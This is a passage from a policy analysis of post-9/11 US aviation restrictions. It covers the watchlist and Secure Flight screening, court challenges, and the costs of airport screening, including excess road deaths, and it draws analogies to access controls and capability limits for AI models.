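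The accepted explanation for the disaster then favors some drafts over others. Warnement quotes the political scientist Deborah Stone, who describes disputes over causes as fights about "the assignment of responsibility". In 2001 much of the blame fell on the screeners, even though the rules allowed the short knives that the hijackers probably carried. In remarks published by the Wilson Center, a former member of the 9/11 Commission's staff admitted to having shared that view, but concluded, after the government had already replaced the screeners, that it missed the fundamental flaws.

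The same facts about an AI-assisted attack could support different explanations. If people concluded that a company had served a customer it should have turned away, identity checks would be the obvious remedy. If they concluded that the model should never have existed, whoever had already drafted a capability limit would have the advantage. If the attacker had downloaded an open-weight model, Congress might require identity checks anyway, although they would not address the cause.

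## Was flying itself ever restricted?

The government restricted flying several times, starting on the morning of the attacks. Most of these restrictions ended within weeks, and the longest-lasting ones applied to small groups of pilots. Neither of the aviation security bills that Congress debated in 2001 would have reduced the number of flights.

### The ground stop

At 9:25 a.m. on September 11, the FAA banned all civilian aircraft in the country from taking off. The National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021) describes this as the first national ground stop in US history. Twenty minutes later, after a third hijacked plane had hit the Pentagon, the agency ordered all aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. According to the FAA's chronology, more than 4,500 aircraft were then flying on instrument flight plans. By 12:15 p.m., no commercial or private flights remained over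 the 48 contiguous states.

For airlines, this capability limit lasted about two days. On September 12, Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta let diverted flights finish their journeys with only their original passengers on board. At 11 a.m. the next day, he reopened the airspace to US airlines. FlightGlobal reported that foreign airlines had to wait until they could show they met the new security rules. The conditions for reopening included searching every aircraft and ending curbside check-in, but they did not cap the number of flights.

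Airlines then cut their schedules, although no government rule required them to. On a typical weekday before the attacks, 1.6 million passengers traveled on 40,000 flights. A week after the attacks, only 60 percent of commercial flights had returned, and all the airlines had announced "permanent" schedule cuts of at least 20 percent, according to the trade publication AIN (2007).

### Reagan National Airport

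Reagan National, a few miles from the White House and the Capitol, came closest to a lasting closure. Schultz (2010), in *The Near Death of Reagan National Airport After 9/11*, recounts that the Bush administration shut it indefinitely at the urging of the Secret Service. It reopened on October 4, after about three weeks, with six airlines flying to eight cities. Ho (2001), in *Reagan National Airport reopens with elaborate security precautions*, reported that flight paths now avoided monuments and government offices. The remaining limits on commercial flights ended in April 2002.

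Private aircraft, mostly corporate jets, could not use Reagan National Airport until October 2005. The National Business Aviation Association, a trade group for companies that use these jets, estimated that the ban cost businesses $280 million, according to The Washington Times (2005). Business aviation groups were lobbying against the ban, so they had a reason to choose a high figure. When private flights returned, each had to carry an armed security officer and stop first at one of 12 "gateway" airports, CBS News reported. The government also allowed only 48 of these flights a day, which restricted the amount of flying as well as who could fly. Private pilots still had to follow the same rules twenty years after the attacks, according to Chan's *Restrictions and Regulations*, a history published by the FAA.

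One small airport, Meigs Field on Chicago's lakefront, closed for good. It reopened after the attacks, but in March 2003 Mayor Richard Daley had its runway dug up overnight, citing the risk of terrorism. For years he had wanted to turn the land into a park, so security may have been mostly an excuse.

### Private flying

Private planes elsewhere returned to the air in stages. Pilots flying under instrument rules, who file a flight plan and follow controllers' instructions, could take off again on September 14. Most pilots who navigate by sight had to wait until September 19, and then had to stay away from 30 major airports. In early October the FAA still barred news helicopters from flying over the 30 largest cities, according to RCFP's *Helicopter ban lifted for some airspace* (2001). Most of these operations were close to normal by the end of October. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Price Too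 High* cites an industry estimate that businesses at small airports lost $400 million in the weeks after the attacks.

The restrictions around Washington lasted much longer. The government closed the airspace within 25 nautical miles of the city to private flights and reduced the radius to 15 in December. Three small Maryland airports inside the smaller zone stayed shut until February 2002 to everyone except emergency services, though owners had one chance in October to move their planes out. One of the airports, College Park, lost more than $15,000 a day.

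When the three airports reopened, pilots had to be fingerprinted and pass a background check to use them. They also had to file a flight plan for every trip and identify themselves with a secret code. These rules were formally an access control, since any pilot who passed the checks could fly. But Lee Schiek, the director of the College Park airport, said that while federal officials considered it open with restrictions, "our pilots say it is closed with certain exceptions." Activity there fell by 92 percent, and only 22 of its 90 planes remained.

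In 2003 the government added a larger zone, reaching 30 nautical miles from each of the region's three main airports, but didn't give controllers enough staff to handle the extra flight plans. Pilots sometimes waited up to an hour for clearance. Chan describes one who crashed after running out of fuel while waiting to enter the zone.

Access controls can therefore reduce an activity almost as much as a ban, if the checks are burdensome enough or the alternatives are easy. Most of College Park's pilots moved to airports outside the zone. If the government required strict identity checks for hosted AI models, some users might similarly switch to open-weight models.

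### Crop-dusters and flight students

Crop-dusters were the only type of aircraft that the government singled out because of their capabilities. FBI investigators found that suspected terrorists had visited a crop-dusting company in Belle Glade, Florida, on eight weekends. Suspects had also researched how much fuel and chemicals the planes could carry. According to AIN's *Agplanes gathered dust during trio of groundings* (2007), crop-dusters returned to the air with other private planes on September 14, but the government grounded them again on September 16 for about a day and on September 23 for about two days.

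The last ban applied to any aircraft equipped for agricultural work, regardless of the pilot's record. It affected about 3,500 agricultural pilots, according to HeraldNet's *Crop-dusters remain grounded as FBI probes possible terrorist threat*. Attorney General John Ashcroft told Congress there was "no clear indication of the time or place" of an attack.

Reports disagree about what the bans cost. The pilots' trade association told VOA that the bans had been extremely costly to the country's 2,500 crop-dusting businesses, most of them small family firms, in one of their busiest seasons. But some operators in California told television reporters that September was their slowest time of year. In Georgia, cotton went unpicked because farmers needed planes to spray it with defoliant first.

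Other measures soon replaced the grounding. Owners made their aircraft harder to steal by removing batteries, chaining propellers and parking trucks across taxiways. Florida began requiring agricultural pilots to submit their certificates and register their aircraft, so that the FBI could learn of every flight.

The government also stopped most flight training, because the hijackers who flew the planes had trained at American schools. The ban affected everyone learning to fly, but the FAA lifted most of it on September 22. According to the Congressional Research Service, both bills before Congress required background checks for students who wanted to train on certain classes of aircraft. Under the final law, a school had to notify the attorney general before training a foreigner to fly an aircraft of 12,500 pounds or more, and the attorney general had 45 days to object. This was purely an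 access control, and it burdened foreign students and the schools that taught them, while Americans could take the same lessons without the check. The TSA later took over the checks and still runs them.

### Passenger numbers

The table shows how many passengers US airlines carried on scheduled domestic and international flights. The annual totals are sums of the monthly figures in FRED's *Enplanements for U.S. Air Carrier Domestic and International, Scheduled Passenger Flights*. They count each boarding, so a traveler who changes planes once counts twice.

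| Year | Passengers (millions) | Compared with 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 669.3 | – |
| 2001 | 625.1 | −6.6% |
| 2002 | 616.2 | −7.9% |
| 2003 | 647.5 | −3.3% |
| 2004 | 703.7 | +5.1% |
| 2005 | 738.6 | +10.4% |
| 2025 | 971.9 | +45.2% |

Airline traffic regained its earlier level in 2004. Seasonally adjusted traffic reached its August 2001 level in March, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. The bureau's *Airline Travel Since 9/11* notes that, without that adjustment, the record set in August 2001 stood until July 2004.

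The 2025 total was about 1 percent below the 2024 total, but FOX 32 Chicago's *Americans shatter air travel record in 2025* reports that a record 904 million people passed through TSA checkpoints. The two figures can move in different directions because the checkpoint count includes passengers on foreign airlines and usually counts a connecting traveler only once.

The recession that lasted from March to November 2001 may have stopped air traffic from growing, but it can't explain the sudden fall that began in September. From March to August, US airlines carried almost exactly as many passengers as in the same months of 2000. From September to December, they carried 22 percent fewer than a year earlier.

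Ito and Lee (2003), in *Assessing the Impact of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks*, separated the two causes more carefully. They used monthly data on domestic flights from 1986 to November 2003 to estimate how air travel normally varied with unemployment, the size of the labor force and the season. They also allowed for the Iraq War and the 2003 SARS epidemic. The attacks caused an immediate drop of about 31 percent, which had almost disappeared by February 2002. They also caused a further loss of about 7.4 percent, which showed no sign of shrinking. Some of this second loss came from the inconvenience of the new screening.

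In the year to November 2003, domestic traffic, measured in miles flown by paying passengers, was 7.9 percent below its peak. Ito and Lee attributed about 94 percent of that gap to the attacks. The true share may be higher, because they treated all unemployment as an economic cause, including jobs lost because of the attacks.

They also warned that they had only 27 months of data and that the recovery might not be over. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Estimated Impacts of September 11th on US Travel* (2006), which had data up to June 2004 and included international flights, found no statistically significant permanent drop. But until 2004, air travel stayed below the range the bureau had forecast from earlier trends. The attacks therefore set airline growth back several years, mainly because people chose to fly less.

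### Why did no one try to reduce flying permanently?

No senior official seems to have proposed a permanent cut in air travel. Capping flights would not have been new, since federal rules already limited takeoffs and landings at Reagan National and two New York airports to control congestion. Four explanations for the lack of such a proposal are plausible, and some have much better evidence than others.

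The best-documented reason for not permanently cutting flights is that the government wanted life to look normal again. According to the Congressional Research Service, the main issue in Congress was how much federal involvement it would take to make flying safer and restore public confidence. At Chicago's O'Hare airport on September 27, 2001, President Bush announced more air marshals, money for stronger cockpits and National Guard troops at airports. He also urged Americans to start flying again, and a permanent cut in flights would have worked against that message. Jim Moran, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, made a similar argument about private flights at Reagan National, saying that keeping them out "sends the wrong signal."

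There is also good evidence that the government worried about the economy. In a late 2001 statement published by AIF, the airline industry claimed that more than 10 million American jobs depended on aviation. It reached that number by counting 15 outside jobs for every airline job, which seems generous. The industry wanted help, and Congress approved aid for airlines before the end of September. The aid shows that Congress thought the industry was worth saving, but not that anyone considered reducing air travel and rejected the idea because of the cost.

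Officials mostly treated people, not aircraft, as the source of the danger. The checks on passengers and foreign flight students fit this view, but the crop-duster bans do not. Officials could have described the aircraft itself as the threat, since an airliner full of fuel was dangerous because of its size and speed. The surviving record is less clear about why they mostly focused on people.

The last explanation is that too many people flew for a permanent cut to be politically possible. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Airline passengers waited about three weeks to use Reagan National again, while private pilots waited four years. The difference could reflect the number of voters affected, but airline passengers also went through security screening, which most private flyers did not. Private flyers had influential supporters, yet according to CBS News it still took "incessant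 lobbying" and intervention by Congress to get them back into the airport.

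## How do the No Fly List and Secure Flight decide who may board?

Airline traffic recovered under a condition that did not exist in 2001. An airline may not issue a boarding pass for a US flight until the TSA has used a system called Secure Flight to compare the passenger's details with government lists. This access control keeps very few people off planes, but it sends many more to extra screening, some of them only because their details resemble those of someone on a list.

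### From booking to gate

A traveler who books a flight must give the airline their full name, date of birth and gender. Some travelers also enter a trusted traveler number, or a number showing that the government has already dealt with a case of mistaken identity involving them. The airline sends these details to the TSA about three days before departure, or immediately if the booking is made after that.

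The TSA's computers check passengers against the No Fly List and the Selectee List. People on the No Fly List may not board, while people on the Selectee List may fly after extra screening. Both lists are part of the terrorist watchlist, the government's consolidated dataset of known or suspected terrorists. The software also looks for near matches, because a name written in a script such as Arabic can have several English spellings. TSA analysts review possible matches by hand and can consult the FBI-run center that maintains the watchlist.

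For most passengers, the TSA then allows the airline to issue a boarding pass. If the passenger is a selectee, the airline prints "SSSS" on the pass, and officers at the checkpoint pat the passenger down, search their bags and test for traces of explosives. The government may also put an air marshal on the flight, according to GAO's August 2025 report *Terrorist Watchlist*. If the passenger appears to be on the No Fly List, the airline cannot issue a pass. The passenger has to show identification at the counter, which clears up some false matches, and cannot board if the match holds.

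At the checkpoint, an officer checks the traveler's identification, which since May 2025 has generally had to meet the federal REAL ID standard. The officer is also supposed to apply the right level of screening, but GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014) found that screeners sometimes applied the wrong one and that the TSA had no system for finding out why. The TSA later traced errors to inattention and issued new procedures, after which errors fell.

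### Getting onto the watchlist

Intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement nominate people for the watchlist. Nominations for suspected international terrorism go through the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a larger, classified database. *The Terrorist Watchlist*, from the Congressional Research Service, put that database at about 2.5 million identities in October 2020. Only the FBI can nominate someone for purely domestic terrorism. The FBI-run Threat Screening Center, known until March 2025 as the Terrorist Screening Center, makes the final decision on both kinds of nomination.

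The usual test is "reasonable suspicion". The government must know or reasonably suspect that the person has engaged, is engaging or intends to engage in terrorism, which includes preparing or aiding an attack. The government does not need a criminal charge or conviction. In ordinary policing, reasonable suspicion lets an officer stop someone briefly but not arrest them.

To be placed on the No Fly List, a person must also pose a threat of terrorism against an aircraft, the US homeland or a US government facility abroad, or pose a threat of violent terrorism anywhere and be capable of carrying it out. The table summarizes GAO's account of each part of the watchlist. "US persons" are citizens, nationals and permanent residents.

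| Part of the watchlist | Test | Possible effect on US persons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Fly List | Reasonable suspicion plus one of the threats above | Cannot board flights to, from, within or over the United States |
| Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion plus secret criteria | Extra screening, perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion | Same as for the Selectee List |
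| Other known or suspected terrorists | Reasonable suspicion | Permanent residents may be denied citizenship or entry |
| Exceptions | A connection to a known or suspected terrorist | Citizens may be denied expedited screening |

The last row means that the watchlist includes people whom the government does not reasonably suspect of anything.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs, reported in January 2025 that the watchlist included about 1.1 million people, fewer than 6,000 of them US persons. Earlier press reports had given a total of about 2 million, and the screening center does not publish its own count. The No Fly List is much smaller. Senator Dianne Feinstein's office put it at about 81,000 people in 2016.

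Critics consider the tests too weak. Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* objects that an agency can nominate someone who might meet the criteria but probably doesn't. Agencies may also consider race, religion or national origin, as long as none of these is the only reason for the nomination. The Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, analyzed leaked watchlist data and found that almost all the names were Muslim.

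*4th Circuit panel rejects rights to travel and to due process*, published by Papers, Please!, a group that campaigns against identity checks on travelers, reports that the center receives around 113,000 nominations a year and accepts about 99 percent of them. That could mean that the center approves nearly anything, or that agencies weed out weak cases before sending them. The oversight board's evidence is more damaging because, as Just Security reports, the board confirmed that the government prioritizes adding new information over reviewing old information that may no longer be accurate.

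Being on the watchlist also has consequences outside airports. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), agencies consult it for passports, security clearances and gun purchases, and local police check it during traffic stops. *ICE Expands Watchlist Effort* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that a government contractor advertised for an analyst to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement nominate people to a watchlist. The Department of Homeland Security had denied running a database of "domestic terrorists", and the advertisement is consistent with that denial because the job could involve nominations to the existing watchlist.

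### From twelve lists to Secure Flight

The government began consolidating its 12 watchlists in 2003, but this did not immediately change how airlines used them. The TSA sent airlines the No Fly and Selectee lists, and each airline compared them with its own bookings. Airlines used different software and often had little information except names.

Airline staff repeatedly stopped Senator Edward Kennedy in 2004 because "T. Kennedy" resembled an alias on a list. Kennedy told a Senate hearing that fixing the problem had taken weeks and help from Homeland Security Secretary Tom Ridge. Travelers without such help could expect to wait longer. Representative Don Young, who had written the House's aviation security bill, had similar trouble because of another Donald Young.

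The TSA planned a much more ambitious replacement, CAPPS II, named after the computerized profiling system that had flagged some of the hijackers. Commercial data companies would have checked whether passengers were who they claimed to be. The government would then have combined the result with its own intelligence and rated each passenger green, yellow or red. Passengers rated red would not have been allowed to fly. The TSA also wanted to use the system to catch people wanted for violent crimes, which strengthened fears that a tool for stopping hijackers would be used for general policing.

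Opposition grew after news broke that JetBlue had given a defense contractor millions of passenger records for a separate project. Congress blocked CAPPS II until GAO had reviewed it against eight criteria, including accuracy, privacy and a way for passengers to appeal. In February 2004 GAO found that the TSA had fully met only one. The administration abandoned the plan that summer.

Secure Flight, the narrower successor, moved the matching from airlines to the TSA, as the 9/11 Commission had recommended, and dropped the commercial data. It still didn't start until 2009 and didn't cover all airlines until late 2010.

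The main technical improvement was that the TSA required a date of birth from every traveler. Suppose that 1,000 travelers share a name with a person on the No Fly List, and that their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, or about 18,000 possible dates. The chance that at least one of them has the same birth date as the listed person is only about 5 percent. In practice the benefit is smaller, because some records are incomplete and the software has to tolerate near matches.

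### Sorting every passenger

At first, Secure Flight checked passengers only against the two lists. On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit with a bomb hidden in his underwear. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him, and his name was in the National Counterterrorism Center's classified database, but agencies had not put him on either list.

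In response, the TSA began using risk-based rules in 2010 to select passengers for extra screening even if they were not on the watchlist, according to GAO's 2014 report. Quiet Skies, a later program of this type, lasted until 2025. In 2011 the TSA also began checking passengers against more of the watchlist.

That year the TSA also introduced PreCheck, which gives passengers it considers low-risk a quicker and lighter screening. Members of the public can now join by paying a fee, giving their fingerprints and passing a background check. The TSA also used travel data to score other passengers and gave some of them expedited screening for a particular flight. Secure Flight therefore began sorting all passengers into high, low or unknown risk, with ordinary screening for those whose risk is unknown.

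This revived part of CAPPS II, which had also aimed to rate every passenger. It may have met less resistance partly because most people noticed the scores only when they got a shorter line. PreCheck also gave travelers faster screening in return for their fingerprints, and those who declined could still fly.

GAO found that the TSA had no measure of how often Secure Flight missed people who were on the lists. When GAO asked for a list of known matching errors, the agency took several months to produce one, and it was incomplete. The TSA started tracking errors in 2015, and by 2018 it had test data for measuring how many listed people the system would miss.

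### Why accurate screening can still flag mostly innocent people

People on the lists make up a tiny share of passengers, so even a low error rate can produce many more false matches than true ones. For example, assume that:

- 2.5 million people fly each day, about the average number who passed through TSA checkpoints in 2025;
- one passenger in 100,000 is on a list, which makes 25 a day;
- the system catches all 25;
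- it wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others.

The system would then flag about 2,525 people a day, and 2,500 of them would be the wrong person. It would classify 99.9 percent of passengers correctly, yet 99 percent of its flags would be mistakes. In general, the probability that a flagged passenger is really on a list is:

P(listed | flagged) = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of passengers on a list (0.00001), s is the share of them the system catches (1), and f is the share of other passengers it wrongly flags (0.001). With these values, just under 1 percent of flags are correct. To make half of them correct, the TSA would have to cut the false-match rate a hundredfold, to one in 100,000.

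These rates are only illustrative, and the real matching seems to do much better. According to Just Security, the oversight board found that 40 percent of people initially flagged as possible watchlist matches turned out to be someone else. That figure doesn't separate out air passengers, so we can't calculate Secure Flight's error rate from it.

A correct match shows only that a passenger is on a list, not that they are about to attack a plane. The 25 correct matches a day in the example add up to more than 9,000 a year. If one of those passengers intended an attack, all the other matches would still be false alarms about an attack, even though they were correct.

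Searching thousands of harmless people for a few minutes each may still be worthwhile if it stops one bomb. Banning them from flying is much harder to justify, which is a good reason for the No Fly List to have a stricter test than the Selectee List. The same arithmetic applies whenever a company or government looks for a few dangerous people among millions of harmless ones, including when it checks the identities of AI users.

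### Getting a mistake corrected

Travelers who think the government has wrongly delayed them or kept them off a flight can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. If the TSA has confused them with someone on the watchlist, it adds them to a "Cleared List" and they receive a number to enter when they book.

US persons filed roughly 20,000 complaints between December 2021 and September 2023. GAO's 2025 report found that only 289 of them, or 1.5 percent, were related to the watchlist. Most of the others had causes such as random selection for screening. The government left the status of 171 of the 289 people unchanged, removed 88 from the watchlist and moved nine to a less restrictive part of it. The remaining 21 had never been on it.

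About a third of the 268 people who were actually on the watchlist came off it after complaining. Some may never have belonged there, and others may have been listed for good reasons that no longer applied, such as ties to a suspect that they had since cut. Either way, it is worrying that it took a complaint to remove them.

The government usually refuses to tell people whether they are on the watchlist, even if they complain. It makes an exception for US persons who have been unable to board because they are on the No Fly List. They can ask for confirmation and, where possible, the reasons, and then submit evidence. If they appeal, the head of the TSA can keep them on the list, take them off or send the case back to the screening center.

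Only nine people asked why they were on the No Fly List during the period GAO studied. The government moved one to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open when the period ended. The one person who appealed to the head of the TSA stayed on the No Fly List.

GAO made 24 recommendations, including annual reviews of some nominations and deadlines for handling complaints. The agencies that commented agreed with all the recommendations addressed to them, but by August 2025 the government had fully carried out only one.

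### Three court cases

The No Fly exception resulted from the lawsuit *Latif v. Holder*. Thirteen US citizens, several of them military veterans, sued after airlines refused to let them board. The government had answered their complaints with letters that did not say whether they were on the list. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon, Anna Brown, ruled that this violated their right to due process because they could not contest reasons they did not know. The government then created the current procedure. *Mislabeled as a Threat*, a report by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, links this change to the ruling. A federal appeals court upheld the new procedure in 2019.

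Twenty-three people who believed they were on the wider watchlist challenged it in *Elhady v. Kable*, saying that it restricted their travel and branded them as terrorists without giving them a chance to respond. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia (2019) ruled in their favor, but the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision (*Elhady v. Kable*, 2021). It held that the government has broad latitude to regulate travel and guard borders, and that the delays the plaintiffs described did not infringe a constitutional liberty. Lawfare noted that two other appeals courts had already upheld watchlists.

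Papers, Please! objected that the judges had treated losing access to air travel as minor because people could still cross the ocean by boat. A legal essay, *Elhady Reversed*, argues that courts defer so routinely to national security claims that they understate the harm to people on the list and the risk of mistakes. Still, the rulings in *Latif* and *Elhady* are compatible, because the *Latif* plaintiffs could not fly at all, while the typical complaint in *Elhady* was delay. Together, the rulings give the most protection to people on the smallest list and very little to everyone else.

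The third case concerned whether the government could end a lawsuit by taking the plaintiff off the list. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, alleged that FBI agents questioned him in Sudan about his mosque in Portland, Oregon, and offered to help get him off the No Fly List if he became an informant. Fikre refused. He says that the United Arab Emirates later detained him for 106 days at the FBI's request. He then lived in Sweden until 2015, unable to fly home.

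The government removed Fikre from the list in 2016, three years after he sued, and argued that this left the courts nothing to decide. It also warned that letting such cases continue could force it to disclose classified information, according to The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case*. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that his removal ended the case. The government had promised not to put Fikre back on the list based on "currently available information", but that did not rule out relisting him if he behaved the same way again. The ruling let the lawsuit continue without deciding whether the government had broken the law.

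*Fikre* could have a wider practical effect. GAO reports that when someone who has filed a watchlist-related complaint also sues, the screening center's redress office gives agencies ten days to update their information, which can lead to the person's removal. After *Fikre*, removal no longer reliably ends the lawsuit.

### The argument over secrecy

The government defends secrecy mainly by arguing that telling suspects they are on the watchlist could expose informants or surveillance methods. Suspects might also destroy evidence or change their behavior. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, who wrote the appeals court's opinion in *Elhady*, thought the stakes justified considerable deference. He wrote that the watchlist "lies at the very heart" of efforts to identify people who might cause irretrievable loss, as quoted in Israel Hayom's *Appeals court upholds constitutionality of terror watchlist*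 (2021).

Terrorists remain interested in aircraft. O'Connor (2026) reported in *Terrorism threats add to Americans' air travel concerns this holiday season* that al-Qaeda was promoting the slogan "one plane is enough" after a FlyDubai pilot allegedly tried to crash a flight in September 2026. The Department of Homeland Security said there were no credible threats to US aviation. Terrorists' interest in aircraft is a better argument for security in general than for the watchlist, which only helps against people the government already suspects. The experts O'Connor cites worried mainly about individuals acting alone, including insiders.

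Critics reply that the government has never publicly shown that the watchlist contributes meaningfully to security. Just Security's article calls for ways to measure whether the list is useful. It also supports a compromise suggested by the oversight board, which would let lawyers with security clearances see classified evidence and argue on their clients' behalf. This would address much of the government's concern about disclosure, but it would help only people who can find and pay such a lawyer.

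Outsiders can't see the evidence, so they depend on official reviewers who can. President Trump dismissed the oversight board's Democratic members within days of its watchlist report. By April 2026 the board had one member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

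## What did airport screening cost, and did it prevent attacks?

The watchlist affects few travelers directly, but physical screening takes time from everyone who flies. When airports became slower, some people stayed home and others drove, which is much more dangerous per mile. Economists have good evidence that screening reduced flying, but much weaker evidence of how many people died on the roads as a result.

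It is even harder to tell whether screening prevented attacks, because there is no record of attacks that nobody attempted. The strongest evidence is for two cheap changes, locked cockpit doors and passengers who fight back, which together made the September 11 hijackings much harder to repeat.

### Passengers who stopped flying

Before 9/11, airlines screened about 5 percent of checked bags for explosives. Once the TSA began screening nearly all of them, passengers at most airports had to take their suitcases to a separate screening area before or after check-in. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, asked whether the new screening put people off flying. It might also have reassured nervous passengers.

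Comparing traffic before and after the change would not have settled the question, because the economy and the public mood were changing too. Instead, the economists used the fact that the TSA introduced its measures at different airports on different dates. Federal passenger screeners started work in Baltimore in April 2002 and reached the last airports in November. Baggage screening began at New York's JFK airport on October 29, 2002, but the study dates its start in Atlanta to January 1, 2003. Atlanta therefore shows roughly what would have happened at JFK without baggage screening:

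effect = (change in passengers at JFK) − (change in passengers at Atlanta)

Anything that affected both airports equally, such as a terrorism scare, cancels out. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Blalock and colleagues applied it to airports across the country, using a government sample of one in ten domestic tickets from 1999 to 2003. They counted each airline's passengers on each direct route and left out the third quarter of 2001, when the attacks occurred.

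The method could still give a wrong result if JFK had lost passengers for some local reason that autumn. To check, the economists looked at people changing planes, who took the same flights but had already gone through security elsewhere. A local problem should have reduced their numbers too.

| Passengers | Baggage screening, all airports | Baggage screening, 50 busiest airports | Federal passenger screeners, all airports |
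| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting a trip | −6.3% | −9.5% | −0.4%* |
| Starting a trip under 500 miles | −11.6% | −15.7% | −3.5%* |
| Changing planes | +4.6%* | +3.8%* | −0.2%* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero. All figures are approximate.

Baggage screening reduced the number of people starting trips but had no clear effect on the number changing planes. This difference is strong evidence that screening caused the fall. Airlines did not raise fares or cut flights when baggage screening began, so neither explains the fall.

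Replacing private passenger screeners with federal ones made almost no difference to demand for air travel, but that doesn't rule out a burden on passengers. Stricter searches may have deterred some people while extra staff and greater confidence attracted others. Private firms may also have provided worse service once they knew they would soon lose their contracts, which would have made the federal screeners look better by comparison.

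The size of the effect is plausible. A typical one-way trip in the data cost $180 and took about six hours, which travelers valued at another $150. If baggage screening added half an hour, it raised the total cost by $12.50, or 3.8 percent. Earlier research suggested that a 1 percent rise in cost reduces air travel by at least 1.6 percent, which implies a fall of about 6 percent. But the half hour is a guess, and 15 minutes would imply a fall of only 3 percent.

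The study treated seven airports as having no baggage screening, because they had built the screening machines into their conveyor systems and passengers never had to deal with them. It therefore measured the inconvenience of screening, much of which better design could remove. Blalock and colleagues expected demand to recover as other airports built in their machines too. They could not test this, because after the first quarter of 2003 no airports without baggage screening remained for comparison.

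People who kept flying lost time to screening. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, estimated in 2006 that the time lost in 2005 was worth $2.76 billion, based on the TSA's assumption of ten extra minutes per trip. The figure may be higher, because travelers allow time for the longest line they might face. The average wait at the 15 busiest airports was seldom more than five minutes, but waits in Los Angeles could reach 133 minutes.

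### Road deaths after the attacks

*Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) estimated that about 1,595 more Americans than usual died on the road in the year after the attacks, six times the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. Gigerenzer, a psychologist, argued that people overreact to "dread risks", rare events that kill many people at once.

Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal road crashes for each calendar month from 1996 to 2000 and added nine, because 2001 had been running slightly above that average before September. Fatal crashes exceeded this adjusted baseline in every month from October 2001 to September 2002, by a total of 1,505. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that gives 1,595 additional deaths.

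Americans also drove more. In the last three months of 2001, mileage on rural interstate highways was 5.2 percent higher than a year earlier, compared with growth of about 1 percent before the attacks. A year later, mileage had fallen only 0.2 percent from this unusually high level, though Gigerenzer took the end of the growth as a sign that traffic was back to normal. People were still driving a lot when the extra road deaths disappeared, so extra mileage may not explain all of them.

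Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon produced a higher estimate in 2009. To control for weather and road conditions, they used deaths in commercial vehicle crashes, since truck drivers would not otherwise have flown. They attributed 327 deaths a month in late 2001 to travelers' response to the attacks, and as many as 2,300 in total. Only about 185 of the 327 came from additional driving. Stress might explain some of the others, since a study in Israel found that fatal road accidents rose a few days after terrorist attacks.

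These totals change with the details of the analysis. Another version of the abstract of Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon's *Driving fatalities after 9/11* gives 344 deaths a month and about 2,170 in total. An early version put the total at 1,200, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths* (2005).

Researchers disagree about the number of extra road deaths even for the first three months. Gigerenzer originally estimated 353 from October to December 2001, as Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll* reported, while the 2009 study implies 981. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan estimated 1,018 by extrapolating from the trend earlier in 2001. They also found that only about 1 percent of the increase was on rural interstates, that most of it was on local roads, and that pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share. If people had simply driven where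 they would have flown, more of the deaths should have been on long-distance highways.

How people travel after an attack also depends on the alternatives available to them. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) found that the increase in driving after 9/11 depended more on how many highways and cars a region had than on how close it was to New York. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains, but they also drove less, and road deaths did not rise. Ayton, Murray and Hampton found 214 extra cycling casualties in the six months after the 2005 London bombings, an increase of 15.4 percent, but no detectable increase in car accidents (*Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*).

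### Fear or inconvenience?

The hijackers bear most of the blame for the road deaths if people drove because they were afraid to fly, but the government's response led to the deaths if people drove to avoid security lines. Daniel Simon, one of the economists behind the 2007 and 2009 studies, told the Cornell newspaper that they "cannot distinguish at all" between these explanations. Fear and longer waits both began in September 2001 and affected every airport in the country, so their effects are hard to separate.

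The Mercatus Center noted that between the years ending in June 2001 and June 2003, air traffic fell by 26 percent on trips under 250 miles but by only 1 percent on those over 2,500 miles. Inconvenience could explain this pattern, because a fixed delay is a bigger nuisance on a short trip. Fear could also explain it, because a frightened traveler can easily drive 200 miles but will probably not drive across the country.

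The 2007 study avoids this problem for baggage screening, since fear did not rise suddenly at each airport on the day its machines started. But baggage screening can't explain the road deaths of late 2001, because the TSA did not begin it until September 2002. Inconvenience may still have contributed, since passengers already had to arrive earlier and go through more searches.

The extra crashes that Gigerenzer found ended in September 2002, just as baggage screening was spreading. Screening could still have caused road deaths. Even a hundred more deaths over three months would be hard to detect, because the number of fatal crashes in a single month could differ from its five-year average by more than a hundred.

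### Did screening cause 500 road deaths a year?

A much-repeated claim is that airport screening causes 500 extra road deaths in the United States every year. The security technologist Schneier, in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, traced the version he had used to a footnote in a book by John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer. The footnote cites the 2007 study by Blalock and colleagues, which contains no annual figure. It does contain a rough calculation for the last quarter of 2002:

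1. Baggage screening reduced trips by 6.3 percent, or 3.2 million.
2. Each trip involved an average of 2.7 boardings, so passengers boarded planes 8.6 million fewer times.
3. Every million lost boardings led to 15 more road deaths, which makes 129.

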